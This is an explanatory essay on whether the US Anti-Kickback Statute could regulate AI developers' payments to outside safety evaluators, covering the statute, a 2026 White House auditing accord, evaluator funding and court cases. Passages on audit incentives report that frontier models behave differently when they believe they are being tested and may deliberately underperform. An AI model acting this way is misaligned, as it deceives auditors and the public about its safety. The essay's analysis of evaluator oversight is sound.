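# Can the US Anti-Kickback Statute govern how AI developers pay outside safety evaluators?

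## What the Anti-Kickback Statute forbids and what it exempts

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony in the United States to knowingly pay or accept money for patient referrals, or for a recommendation to buy something, if a federal health programme may cover the cost. These programmes include Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Congress passed the first version in 1972 and has since raised the penalties, widened the scope and added many exemptions.

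AI developers have a similar payment problem. They choose and pay many of their evaluators, the outside people and organisations that test their models or check their safety practices. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to report favourably, much as a doctor who gets money from a laboratory has a reason to order its tests. Could the Anti-Kickback Statute govern those fees?

As written, the Anti-Kickback Statute could almost never govern how AI developers pay outside safety evaluators. It covers only payments connected with goods and services that a federal health care programme may pay for, and hardly any evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) involve these. A developer could pay for a glowing safety report without breaking this law, although it might well break others. A new law could still borrow parts of the statute, especially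 the liability for both those who pay and those who are paid, and the exemptions that a regulator can revise. Other parts would be hard to reuse because they depend on the government paying for the goods and services.

### The offence

In a simple case, a blood-testing laboratory pays a doctor $50 for every Medicare patient whose sample the doctor sends in. This arrangement meets every element of the offence in 42 U.S.C. § 1320a–7b(b).

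The first element is remuneration, which means anything of value. The statute covers "any remuneration (including any kickback, bribe, or rebate)", whether direct or indirect, open or hidden, in cash or in kind. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) investigates fraud in these programmes. Its guide for new physicians, *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, gives free rent, expensive hotel stays and excessive pay for consultancies as examples. Overpaying a doctor for consulting can be a kickback even if the doctor does real work for the money.

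One paragraph of the statute applies to whoever "solicits or receives" the remuneration, and a second, similarly worded paragraph applies to whoever "offers or pays" it. The doctor and the laboratory therefore commit separate offences. The deal need not go through. A laboratory that makes the offer with the necessary intent has committed an offence even if the doctor turns it down, and so has a doctor who, with that intent, asks for $50 a patient and gets nothing.

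Both must act "knowingly and willfully". Congress added those words in 1980, so an honest accident is not a crime. But in 2010 it added subsection (h), under which a person can be guilty without knowing about the statute or specifically intending to violate it.

The payer must also intend the payment "to induce" one of several acts, and the payee must take it "in return for" one of them. The best known of these acts is referring a patient, though courts disagree about how broadly to read "refer". The others are buying, leasing or ordering something, arranging for someone else to do so, and recommending it. "Recommending" comes closest to what an AI evaluator does when it issues a favourable certification, meaning a report or certificate that says a model or developer meets some standard and that other people rely on.

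Last, the good or service must be one for which a federal health care programme may pay, "in whole or in part". Until 1997 the statute covered only Medicare and state programmes such as Medicaid. It now covers any plan that provides health benefits with direct federal funding, including the schemes for military families and for some veterans' families, but Congress explicitly excepted the health insurance of the government's own civilian employees. Private insurance is not covered either. According to HHS OIG's *General Questions Regarding Certain Fraud and Abuse Authorities*, last updated in April 2026, the statute generally does not apply to hospitals that waive charges for patients who have only commercial insurance. If the doctor in the example treated only privately insured patients, the $50 would generally fall outside the statute too.

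An AI developer's fee to an evaluator can meet most of these elements. The fee is remuneration, the developer pays it and the evaluator receives it, and if the facts were bad, a prosecutor could argue that the developer was buying a recommendation. But the last element usually fails, because Medicare does not pay for a general-purpose chatbot or for a report on whether that chatbot would help someone build a weapon. This is true however large the fee is and however blatantly the developer uses it to buy a good result. It is also true if the Defense Department buys the model, because that purchase is not made under a programme that provides health benefits. The exceptions will mostly be medical software, where Medicare may pay for the product or for the care in which a doctor uses it.

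The Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits the payment itself, so prosecutors do not have to show that a particular medical decision was wrong. This is probably the best reason for people interested in AI evaluation to study the law. According to HHS OIG's guide for physicians, doctors can be guilty even if the patient needed the service and received it, and prosecutors need not show harm to patients or financial loss to the programmes. Doctors cannot justify a payment by saying they would have ordered the test anyway. For AI evaluation, it should be easier to prove that a developer paid a bonus for a pass than to prove that a safety report is wrong, which would often be very hard because two competent evaluators can disagree about what a test result means.

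### Why Congress passed it, and passed it again

In October 1972 the U.S. Congress created the original, much smaller offence by adding two almost identical sections to the Social Security Act, one for Medicare and one for Medicaid. They made it a misdemeanour for anyone providing items or services under the programmes to solicit, offer or receive a kickback or bribe in connection with that work, or a rebate of a fee for referring a patient. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

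Much of the evidence from that period, collected in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Kickbacks Among Medicaid Providers* (1977), concerns nursing homes and the pharmacies that supplied them. A home with a hundred residents is a valuable account for a pharmacist, and its operator decides who gets it. California's attorney general reported in 1968 that operators there commonly required pharmacists to return 25 to 40 percent of the price of the drugs they delivered. One pharmacist who served about 12 homes told the committee of paying 25 percent to the operator of several of them. When the pharmacy tried to cut this to 20 percent, it lost three of the homes.

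In the early 1970s, the committee's staff also sent a questionnaire to every pharmacist in California and to 200 elsewhere, about 4,400 in all, and got 1,792 back. Of those who answered, 755 (42 percent) served nursing homes and said someone had approached them for a kickback. Another 21 percent had not been approached but believed the practice was widespread. The average kickback was 25 percent.

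These percentages call for caution because pharmacists with a grievance were presumably more likely to reply. The questionnaire also defined a kickback as something pharmacists "are forced to pay", although a few respondents admitted that pharmacists often made the first offer. But even if nobody who ignored the questionnaire had ever encountered the practice, the 755 would still be about one in six of everyone the committee asked.

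The 1972 law did little about kickbacks. By June 1977 prosecutors had brought a single case under the kickback provision, and the committee on aging called kickbacks "rampant". Medicaid had grown from $1.5 billion a year to $15.5 billion in a decade. That September the Senate Finance Committee's *Medicare-Medicaid Anti-Fraud and Abuse Amendments of 1977* (1977) argued that the law should be stronger because misdemeanour penalties had not deterred people, other federal criminal laws treated similar conduct as a felony, and federal prosecutors who had tried to use the provision found its wording unclear.

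The next month, Congress made the offence a felony, with a maximum penalty of a $25,000 fine and five years in prison. It also replaced the short list of kickbacks, bribes and rebates with "any remuneration". The broader wording fits the committee on aging's finding that pharmacies had been rewarding nursing homes with colour televisions, boats, prepaid holidays and leased cars. The new text covered anyone who paid or took such rewards, whether or not they provided care, and it added payments for recommending a purchase.

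These reports raise two concerns, cost and judgement. A supplier who gives back a quarter of the price has every reason to raise the price, and the public pays. On judgement, the committee on aging complained that operators "become more concerned with rebates than with care". Only the concern about judgement applies straightforwardly to AI evaluation. When a developer pays an evaluator out of its own funds, no public programme is overcharged, but people who rely on the evaluator's report may still get a worse judgement than they think.

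### Penalties and the False Claims Act

Each violation is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. Congress set these maximums in 2018, replacing those from 1977.

HHS OIG can also exclude an offender from the federal health programmes, which then do not pay for anything that person provides, orders or prescribes. For a doctor with many elderly patients, this may be worse than the fine. A rule printed alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1001.952* (2014) allows exclusion even if the person proves that the payment also had an innocent purpose.

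A kickback can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a separate and older law that lets the government recover money it paid on false claims. A Medicare bill for a blood test that the patient needed and the laboratory performed does not look false, even if a kickback led to the order. In 2010 Congress added subsection (g) to the kickback statute, under which a claim counts as false or fraudulent if it includes items or services "resulting from" a kickback violation. The government still has to connect the claims to the kickback, but it does not have to show that the claim form contains a false statement.

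The U.S. Code (2010) sets liability at three times the government's damages plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. In practice, the penalty applies to each claim. Suppose the laboratory pays its $50 for each of 200 patients, and Medicare pays $100 for each test on a separate claim. The kickbacks total $10,000 and Medicare's payments total $20,000. If every claim resulted from the kickbacks and a court treats the full $20,000 as the loss, triple damages are $60,000. The penalties on 200 claims add at least $1 million before the inflation adjustment, so they make up nearly all of the liability.

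A private person, like a nurse or bookkeeper who has seen the payments, can start such a suit on the government's behalf. If the government takes over the case, the whistleblower usually receives between 15 and 25 percent of the proceeds under the U.S. Code's *Civil actions for false claims*. On a recovery of $1.06 million, that is between $159,000 and $265,000. If the government declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share can reach 30 percent. This reward is important because kickbacks are secret and both parties are happy with them, so a third person needs a reason to report them.

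Enforcement through the False Claims Act is the part of the system that would transfer worst to AI. A suit under that act requires a claim for government money, and both the triple damages and the whistleblower's share depend on that claim. When a private developer pays a private evaluator, there is usually no such claim and no public loss to triple. A kickback law for AI evaluation could still reward whistleblowers, but Congress would have to base the reward on something else, perhaps a share of a fixed fine.

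### Exemptions and safe harbours

Read literally, a ban on giving anything of value to anyone who might send business would cover much ordinary commerce, such as the salaries hospitals pay doctors who order tests in the hospital's own laboratory, or the discounts wholesalers give for large orders. In 1977, Congress exempted wages paid to genuine employees and price reductions that the buyer properly discloses and reflects in what it charges the programme. The Finance Committee wanted providers to seek discounts because these could save Medicare and Medicaid money. The statute now lists twelve exemptions.

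One of the twelve exempts any payment practice that the Secretary of Health and Human Services specifies by regulation, under a power that Congress granted in 1987. The conditions in those regulations are called safe harbours. HHS OIG writes them, and they are published in *§ 1001.952 Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. A payment that meets all the conditions of a safe harbour is not a criminal offence under the statute, and HHS OIG cannot use it as a ground for exclusion. For an outside contractor, the conditions include a written agreement and a method of payment that is fixed in advance at fair market value and does not depend on the volume or value of referrals. Fair market value means roughly what two unconnected parties would agree for the work itself. The laboratory's payment of $50 a patient does not qualify, because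 the doctor's income rises with every referral.

Failing to fit a safe harbour does not make a payment illegal. HHS OIG said in its April 2026 answers that complying with a safe harbour is voluntary, and that a payment outside every safe harbour is assessed on all its facts, including the parties' intent. Suppose a laboratory hires a doctor for nine months to train its staff, at an ordinary hourly rate and with no interest in the doctor's patients. The contract falls outside the contractor safe harbour, which requires a term of at least a year, but there is still no crime because nobody is paying for referrals. A safe harbour protects a contract only if the contract meets every condition, and meeting most of them gives no partial protection.

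HHS OIG holds that a payment at fair market value can still be an unlawful kickback if its purpose is to buy referrals. It rejects the argument, made by some in the health care industry, that such a payment can never be a kickback. The words "fair market value" do not appear in the kickback prohibition, and no safe harbour rests on fair market value alone. OIG's position seems right, and it matters for AI evaluators. A developer could pay an evaluator the market price for a month of testing and still be buying a favourable report, if both understand that a harsh one would end the relationship. A law that only capped fees at the market rate would not prevent this.

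Leaving the exemptions to an agency also makes them easier to change. When HHS OIG added safe harbours in 1999, it explained that Congress had intended "evolving rules" that would keep up with business practices and technology. Methods for testing AI models change faster than those for testing blood, so the case for adaptable exemptions is, if anything, stronger for AI. Until the agency has written its safe harbours, however, honest evaluators and developers have to work under a broad criminal ban and guess how a prosecutor would see their contracts. Health care providers can reduce the guesswork by asking HHS OIG for an advisory opinion on a particular arrangement. An AI version of this process would need an agency with the staff and technical knowledge to answer such requests.

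## An AI developer hires its own auditor under the 2026 White House accord

Six American companies have promised to hire an outside auditor for their AI models by 31 December 2026. They made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the companies' executives signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind.) Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, so these audits are a natural first arrangement to consider under the Anti-Kickback Statute.

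### What the companies agreed to

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, all signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The developer's own controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems they weren't meant to. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

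None of these measures is law. The signatories accepted that legislating them may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), who represents Silicon Valley, objected three days later that the accord had "no penalties" and no timeline, and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes.

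A timeline followed on 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are still voluntary and set no date by which the auditor must finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 30 December even if testing didn't start until the summer.

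The auditor also signs up a month before the standards are due, and the company will write those standards itself. An auditor can't easily price an audit, or decide to turn one down, without knowing what it will measure.

The auditor's job also has two descriptions. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety". An auditor could check controls largely from documents and interviews, but monitoring the model's safety requires access to the model and people who know how to make it misbehave. A developer could hire an auditor for either job and plausibly claim to have complied.

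### What the accord leaves undefined

Schellman CEO Avani Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments or what independence requires, and that it has no rule on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if major risks fall outside the scope. The firm may also have helped design the controls it is judging. Nothing in the accord seems to rule out either problem.

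Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor with a similar interest, argues that a credible audit market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The second argument is openly commercial but still decent, because buyers who cannot tell a thorough audit from a cheap one will tend to choose the cheap one.

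Critics who don't sell audits have noticed the same gaps. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the day after the signing that the pact names no auditors. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The audit firms' financial interest is therefore probably more a reason to distrust the remedy they propose than the gaps they identify. An accreditation scheme that suits a cybersecurity firm might shut out a small nonprofit that is much better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Desai concedes part of this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

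Leaving the terms open for now has some merit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and a definition short enough for the two-page accord would probably have been a bad one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But this lets the companies under audit decide what counts as an independent auditor, at least until legislators do, as Illinois and the sponsors of the proposed FRONTIER Act have begun to. Two weeks before the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned about this kind of arrangement in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), saying that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

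### Who pays evaluators now

The companies will hire from a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes specialists that each do part of the work. Apollo Research tests mainly for deception, Transluce concentrates on evaluations that examine the model's internals, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. All the specialist organisations in the paper's survey are in the United States or the United Kingdom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the field as nascent.

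The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how it was tested. It matched each of the 519 evaluations in those cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations (about 353) themselves, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

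This count treats a quick benchmark run the same as a two-month investigation. It also depends on what developers chose to include in their system cards and what evaluators and funders chose to disclose. The 68 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of how often outsiders appear, but it doesn't measure the quality or independence of their work. Looking at how particular organisations handle money helps in assessing both.

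OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it. The compensation can be a direct payment, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both. OpenAI also says that no payment is ever contingent on the results.

Apollo Research accepts payment and generally asks for fair market value, because it believes evaluators deserve fair pay. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, refuses other grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. The rule on grants is a good one, because a developer could otherwise pay an ordinary fee for the evaluation and reward a favourable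 report separately. But the published norms do not mention contract renewals, which are neither grants nor investments.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and its funders include the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR does use what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning model use that would normally cost money, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

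METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". As examples, she cited its free access to models and its willingness to accept donations from individual lab employees, within limits. METR has since ruled out such donations.

These policies suggest that the field already has something like a professional norm against contingent fees, which depend on what the evaluator finds. Evaluators are also trying to write the norm down, and have proposed minimum conditions for independent work through the AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the conditions cover contingent pay, recusal and access to models. But so far, these policies and conditions are mostly promises that organisations make about themselves, and outsiders cannot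 easily check them. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the terms of the agreement are confidential, and they would normally include the fee.

### Why a paid evaluator leans towards a pass

A ban on contingent fees removes the crudest problem, a bonus for a good result, but the developer still controls almost everything else the evaluator cares about.

Suppose one of the six companies is looking for its auditor in December 2026. It can talk to several candidates, read what each has written about other models, and hire the one it expects to be most lenient, without anyone proposing anything improper. The candidates know this, so anyone who wants the job has a reason to seem easy to deal with before testing anything. Because the accord sets no qualifications, the company can also consider firms that have never tested a frontier model.

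The two sides then agree on the scope, which may be the easiest way to get a favourable report without false statements. If the contract covers whether the company records and follows up safety incidents, but not whether the model can help someone attack a power grid, the report can be accurate and still mislead the public. Developers also influence evaluation methods more generally. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways of designing outside evaluations. The advice may well be sound, since OpenAI has run many tests, but those evaluations will judge OpenAI's own models.

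The developer controls access during the work. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's written reasoning. Reading the reasoning may help an evaluator catch a model that deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test, which its final answers might not reveal. But OpenAI provides this deeper access when it considers it necessary, and evaluators have no right to it. Access to staff may be even more valuable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

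Developers often control publication as well. In the excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, evaluators must get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it printed does not limit its approval to those grounds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed more generous terms in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, and at Anthropic they would have a right to publish and access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

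That is a real improvement on a general right of approval, but the critics Krywko interviewed were still wary. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be a political and commercial question, and called the plan to seat auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who go for drinks with the staff every Friday may find it hard to write a harsh report about them, whoever pays for the audit.

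When the contract ends, the developer decides whether to renew it. An accountant with a thousand clients can lose one without much harm, but an evaluator of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen sizable potential clients, and the others may hear that it was difficult to work with. The developer can also stop providing early access and free credits, so even an evaluator that charges nothing has something to lose.

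Developers sometimes want bad news. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it estimated the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining the model. OpenAI says it changed the procedure in response to their feedback, and it published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. This is good evidence that outside criticism can change what a developer does. But the assessors were advising on method before a release, and a company that is grateful for such advice may feel differently about a public report that its controls have failed.

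### An illustrative calculation

The pull towards a pass is easier to see with numbers. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

An evaluator charges a developer $1 million a year and spends $600,000 of that on the work, leaving a profit of $400,000. A renewal lasts four years, so it would bring the evaluator another $1.6 million in profit. The evaluator believes the chance of renewal is 90 percent after a favourable report and 50 percent after an adverse one. An adverse report therefore costs it, on average, 40 percent of $1.6 million, or $640,000.

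Suppose the evidence calls for an adverse report, but the evaluator issues a favourable one. The evaluator estimates a 5 percent chance that anyone ever proves this. Lawsuits and lost clients would then cost it $10 million, so the expected cost is $500,000. On average, the false report still leaves the evaluator $140,000 better off than an honest one would. An honest report is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 6.4 percent.

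| Assumptions | Expected loss from an adverse report | Expected cost of a false favourable report | Cheaper for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $640,000 | $500,000 | False favourable report |
| Chance of exposure is 10 percent | $640,000 | $1,000,000 | Adverse report |
| Renewal is equally likely after either report | $0 | $500,000 | Adverse report |
| Evaluator only shades a close call: 1 percent chance of exposure, $2 million cost | $640,000 | $20,000 | Favourable report |

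The last row is probably the most realistic. Evaluators more often have to decide whether to call an ambiguous result a serious concern or inconclusive than whether to lie outright. Either label might be defensible, so an evaluator risks little by choosing the one the client prefers.

Exposure is also unlikely because a model may behave differently during an audit than it does afterward. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this recognition in their reasoning. If a model passes an audit and later does something dangerous, the evaluator can often argue, perhaps truthfully, that the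 model behaved well during the test.

The third row suggests that a rule might do the most good by preventing the developer from basing its renewal decision on the report. The evaluator would then lose nothing by being honest, and even a small chance of exposure would deter a false report.

The calculation leaves out several reasons for an auditor to be honest. Many evaluators went into this work because they worry about AI, and would not sell a pass for $140,000. A reputation for toughness can also attract clients who want a report that people will believe. And a large firm with hundreds of other clients might lose far more than $10 million in a scandal, which would make honesty much more profitable. Some of the best evidence on whether paid auditors go easy on their clients comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

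### The engagement against each element of the statute

In a simple case, the developer pays an evaluator $1 million to examine its controls, the evaluator reports favourably, and both expect the contract to continue if no problems arise.

The fee is remuneration, and computing credits very likely are too. Credits that an evaluator can use only to test the donor's own model are arguable, since they are closer to a tool for the job than a reward for it. Credits that the evaluator may spend on its other research are more clearly a benefit. An evaluator that refuses all money from developers, as METR does, could therefore still receive remuneration by accepting computing credits. That alone would not make the arrangement improper, because the other elements would still have to be present.

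The statute's bans on offering or paying kickbacks and on soliciting or receiving them both fit this arrangement as well. If an evaluator hinted while bidding that its reports were never a problem for clients, a prosecutor might treat the hint as soliciting a kickback, even if the developer hired someone else.

It is harder to show that the developer paid "to induce" a recommendation. The developer paid for testing and received it. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the board and does not recommend in that report that anyone buy anything. The argument for inducement is stronger if the developer shows the report to customers, since executives use such reports to choose AI vendors, as Desai points out. Even then, courts might disagree about whether certifying a product counts as recommending or referring, a problem that also arises with doctors who sign certificates for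 payment.

The purpose of the fee matters too. A policy like OpenAI's or Apollo's, under which pay never depends on results, would help the defence but, like a fee at fair market value, would not settle the matter. A prosecutor would look for other evidence, such as an email linking the renewal of the auditor's contract to its conclusions, or a sudden cut in the audit's scope after an unfavourable draft.

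The parties must also have acted "knowingly and willfully". Hoping for repeat business, as almost every contractor does, is not a crime. An evaluator that agrees to trade a pass for a renewal would meet this element, but one that reads each ambiguous result a little generously, without any understanding with the client and perhaps without noticing, would not meet it. In the calculation above, that generous reading was both the safest and the most tempting choice for the evaluator, so a criminal ban on buying reports, modelled on the statute, would have the serious limitation of not covering most of this behaviour.

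Finally, the charge fails because the audits have no link to federal health spending. The White House asked for them but did not offer to fund them, and it is not a health care programme. The charge would fail even if the developer had emailed the auditor a promise to renew its contract in exchange for a pass.

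## The doctor paid to certify patients: is a certificate a referral?

Even if Congress removed the statute's link to health spending, a prosecutor could convict an AI evaluator only by showing that issuing a favourable certification counts as referring someone or recommending something. Judges have argued for decades about what "refer" and "recommend" mean, mostly in cases about doctors and salespeople. Their answers seem to depend on how much power the paid person has over someone else's choice.

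Most of these rulings come from the federal courts of appeals, which usually each cover a region called a circuit. A published ruling binds federal trial courts only in its own circuit, so "refer" can mean different things in different parts of the country.

### Kamal Patel's signature

Kamal Patel was a Chicago doctor who saw about twenty elderly patients a day and prescribed home health care, such as nursing or therapy, to about ten a month. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Kamal Patel* (2015), one home health provider, Grand Home Health Care, lost most of its patients in 2002 or 2003, when some of its partners left to form a competitor. Grand's owners introduced themselves to local doctors, and when that brought in no business, they began offering doctors money for Medicare patients.

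There was no evidence that Patel steered anyone to Grand. Once he had decided that a patient needed home care, his medical assistant gave the patient 10 to 20 brochures from different companies, and the patient picked one. Patel hadn't told the assistant which company to recommend. Two to four of his patients a month went to Grand, and most of the others went elsewhere.

But Medicare would not pay Grand until the patient's doctor had signed Form 485, which certified that the patient was housebound and needed the care. Grand filled in most of the form and often started treatment before Patel signed it. Each month one of Grand's owners, Nixon Encinares, brought Patel the forms and some cash. Grand paid him $400 for each new patient and $300 for each recertification, which Medicare required when care went on for more than 60 days. For a patient who stayed with Grand for six months, Patel therefore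 received $1,000. In a phone call that Encinares recorded in May 2011, Patel asked to meet for the paperwork. When Encinares said money was tight, Patel replied, "So you're not ready for the paperwork right now."

The trial judge found Patel guilty on all seven counts, sentenced him to eight months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $31,900. At Grand's prices, that sum would pay for about 80 to 106 signatures. Nobody disputed that the patients needed home care, and the judge found that Patel would have signed their forms even if they had chosen another company.

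On appeal, Patel argued that to refer a patient means to recommend a particular provider, and that he had never done so. The judges agreed that this was a common meaning but said that "refer" can also mean to authorise care. In Illinois, for example, a physical therapist cannot treat anyone without a doctor's "referral", even if the patient already has a therapist in mind. Patel's office had written "new referral" on its faxes to Grand. Regulations under the Stark Act, a civil law about doctors who send patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest, also define a referral to include certifying and recertifying that a patient needs care.

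Both meanings were plausible, so the judges considered what Congress was trying to prevent. A doctor who sells signatures could refuse to sign for patients whose chosen company won't pay. The doctor could also approve unnecessary care, or care from a company the doctor thinks is bad, and renew that approval every 60 days. The judges called Patel a gatekeeper and wrote, "Without his permission, his patients' independent choices were meaningless." It didn't matter that Grand had already started treating the patients, because Grand could not bill Medicare until Patel signed.

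Patel also claimed that Grand had meant to pay for recommendations but that he had given it only signatures. The judges pointed out that the cash matched the number and type of forms he signed, and that Grand had no reason to pay again for a recommendation when it already had the patient. It was also no defence that he would have signed the forms anyway.

An article published by the American Bar Association argues that the case gave "refer" a new meaning, since the word had generally meant sending a patient to a particular provider. The complaint about the language is fair, since few people would say that Patel referred patients to a company when they had picked it themselves from a pile of brochures. But the result seems right, because someone whose signature is required has more power than someone who only gives advice. Bradley's *Federal District Court Applies Expansive Definition of “Referral”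 to Find Liability* (2021) describes a later case, about paid access to patients' files, in which a federal trial court took the broad reading further.

### A fee for real work

Patel did almost nothing for his money except sign certificates, but an AI evaluator may spend months testing a model. An older case deals with payments for real work.

Alvin Greber, a Pennsylvania cardiologist, ran a company called Cardio-Med that supplied Holter monitors, which patients wear for about a day to record their heartbeat. When another doctor ordered a monitor, Cardio-Med billed Medicare and gave that doctor 40 percent of the payment, up to $65 per patient. It called this an "interpretation fee" for the doctor's initial consultation and for explaining the results to the patient.

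Some of that work was presumably real. But in *United States v. Greber* (1985), the Third Circuit noted evidence that doctors got the fee even when Greber had evaluated the recording himself, and that the fee was higher than Medicare allowed for such services. Greber had also testified in an earlier civil case that a doctor who didn't get the fee "wouldn't be using our service".

Greber argued that paying for work actually done could be a crime only if the sole purpose was to induce future business improperly. The judges held instead that a payment is unlawful "if one purpose of the payment was to induce future referrals", even if it also compensates the doctor for professional services. They relied mainly on the phrase "any remuneration", which Congress had added in 1977. They reasoned that to remunerate someone ordinarily means to pay them for a service, so Congress must have meant to include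 payments for real services. The Fifth Circuit had taken a narrower view of kickbacks in 1979, but it was interpreting the older text, which didn't contain the word "remuneration".

Courts are still adopting this "one purpose" test. AGG's *Lowering the Bar* reports that the Second Circuit adopted it in a whistleblower's case against the drug company Novartis, which allegedly paid doctors to speak at events that had no legitimate audience or never took place.

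*Greber* supports HHS OIG's view that a fee at fair market value can still be a kickback. But if read carelessly, the test would cover too much, because almost everyone who pays a contractor well hopes for some goodwill in return. Patel raised a similar worry in the Seventh Circuit, suggesting that a doctor could go to prison for giving a paid speech at a hospital that later treated some of the doctor's patients. The judges answered that the hospital would have paid for the speech, not the patients. So a prosecutor needs some evidence that the payer was buying referrals, and defendants rarely provide it as plainly as Greber did.

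### Marketers and booking fees

Ten years after *Patel*, the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Mark Sorensen* (2025). Sorensen owned SyMed, a company that distributed orthopaedic braces. He and his partners made a plan in 2015 under which two marketing firms advertised the braces, and interested people left their details and their doctor's. A sales agent then called them and, if they agreed, faxed the doctor a prescription that was complete except for the signature. If the doctor signed, a manufacturer shipped the brace and SyMed's billing agency charged Medicare. SyMed passed 79 percent of the money to the manufacturer, which paid the marketers a total of $13.4 million, based on the number of leads they produced.

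A jury convicted Sorensen of paying for referrals, and the trial judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The appeals court reversed the conviction for lack of evidence. Doctors had declined 80 percent of the orders from the larger marketing firm and regularly ignored those from the smaller one. The marketers had no existing relationship with the doctors to exploit. They proposed care and the doctors made their own decisions, so the court treated the marketers' work as advertising.

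The judges contrasted this with *United States v. Polin*, a 1999 case about a pacemaker salesman who took money for choosing which company would monitor patients' pacemakers. No doctor had overruled his choice in fourteen years, so their approval was little more than a rubber stamp. The judges in *Sorensen* considered whether the paid person had enough informal influence to make the doctor's decision a formality. They had asked at the hearing whether it would matter if every doctor had signed, but their opinion set no percentage.

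They also relied on *United States v. Marchetti*, a 2024 Fifth Circuit case about a marketer. A laboratory first paid him a share of its revenue from the Medicare patients he attracted, and the court found no crime in that because he had no improper influence over the doctors who chose the laboratory. He later worked for two competing laboratories and decided which of them got each sample. The court upheld his conviction for that work because he chose the laboratory himself.

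*Sorensen* did not overrule *Patel*, and the two are fairly easy to reconcile, because Patel could stop Grand from getting paid and Sorensen's marketers had no such power. The weak point of the *Sorensen* ruling is that paying marketers by the lead still gave them a reason to push braces on people who didn't need them. The judges conceded that such campaigns may cause unnecessary spending. They said little about recommendations, because prosecutors had charged Sorensen only under the paragraph on referrals, but they remarked that if the faxes were recommendations, doctors frequently overruled them.

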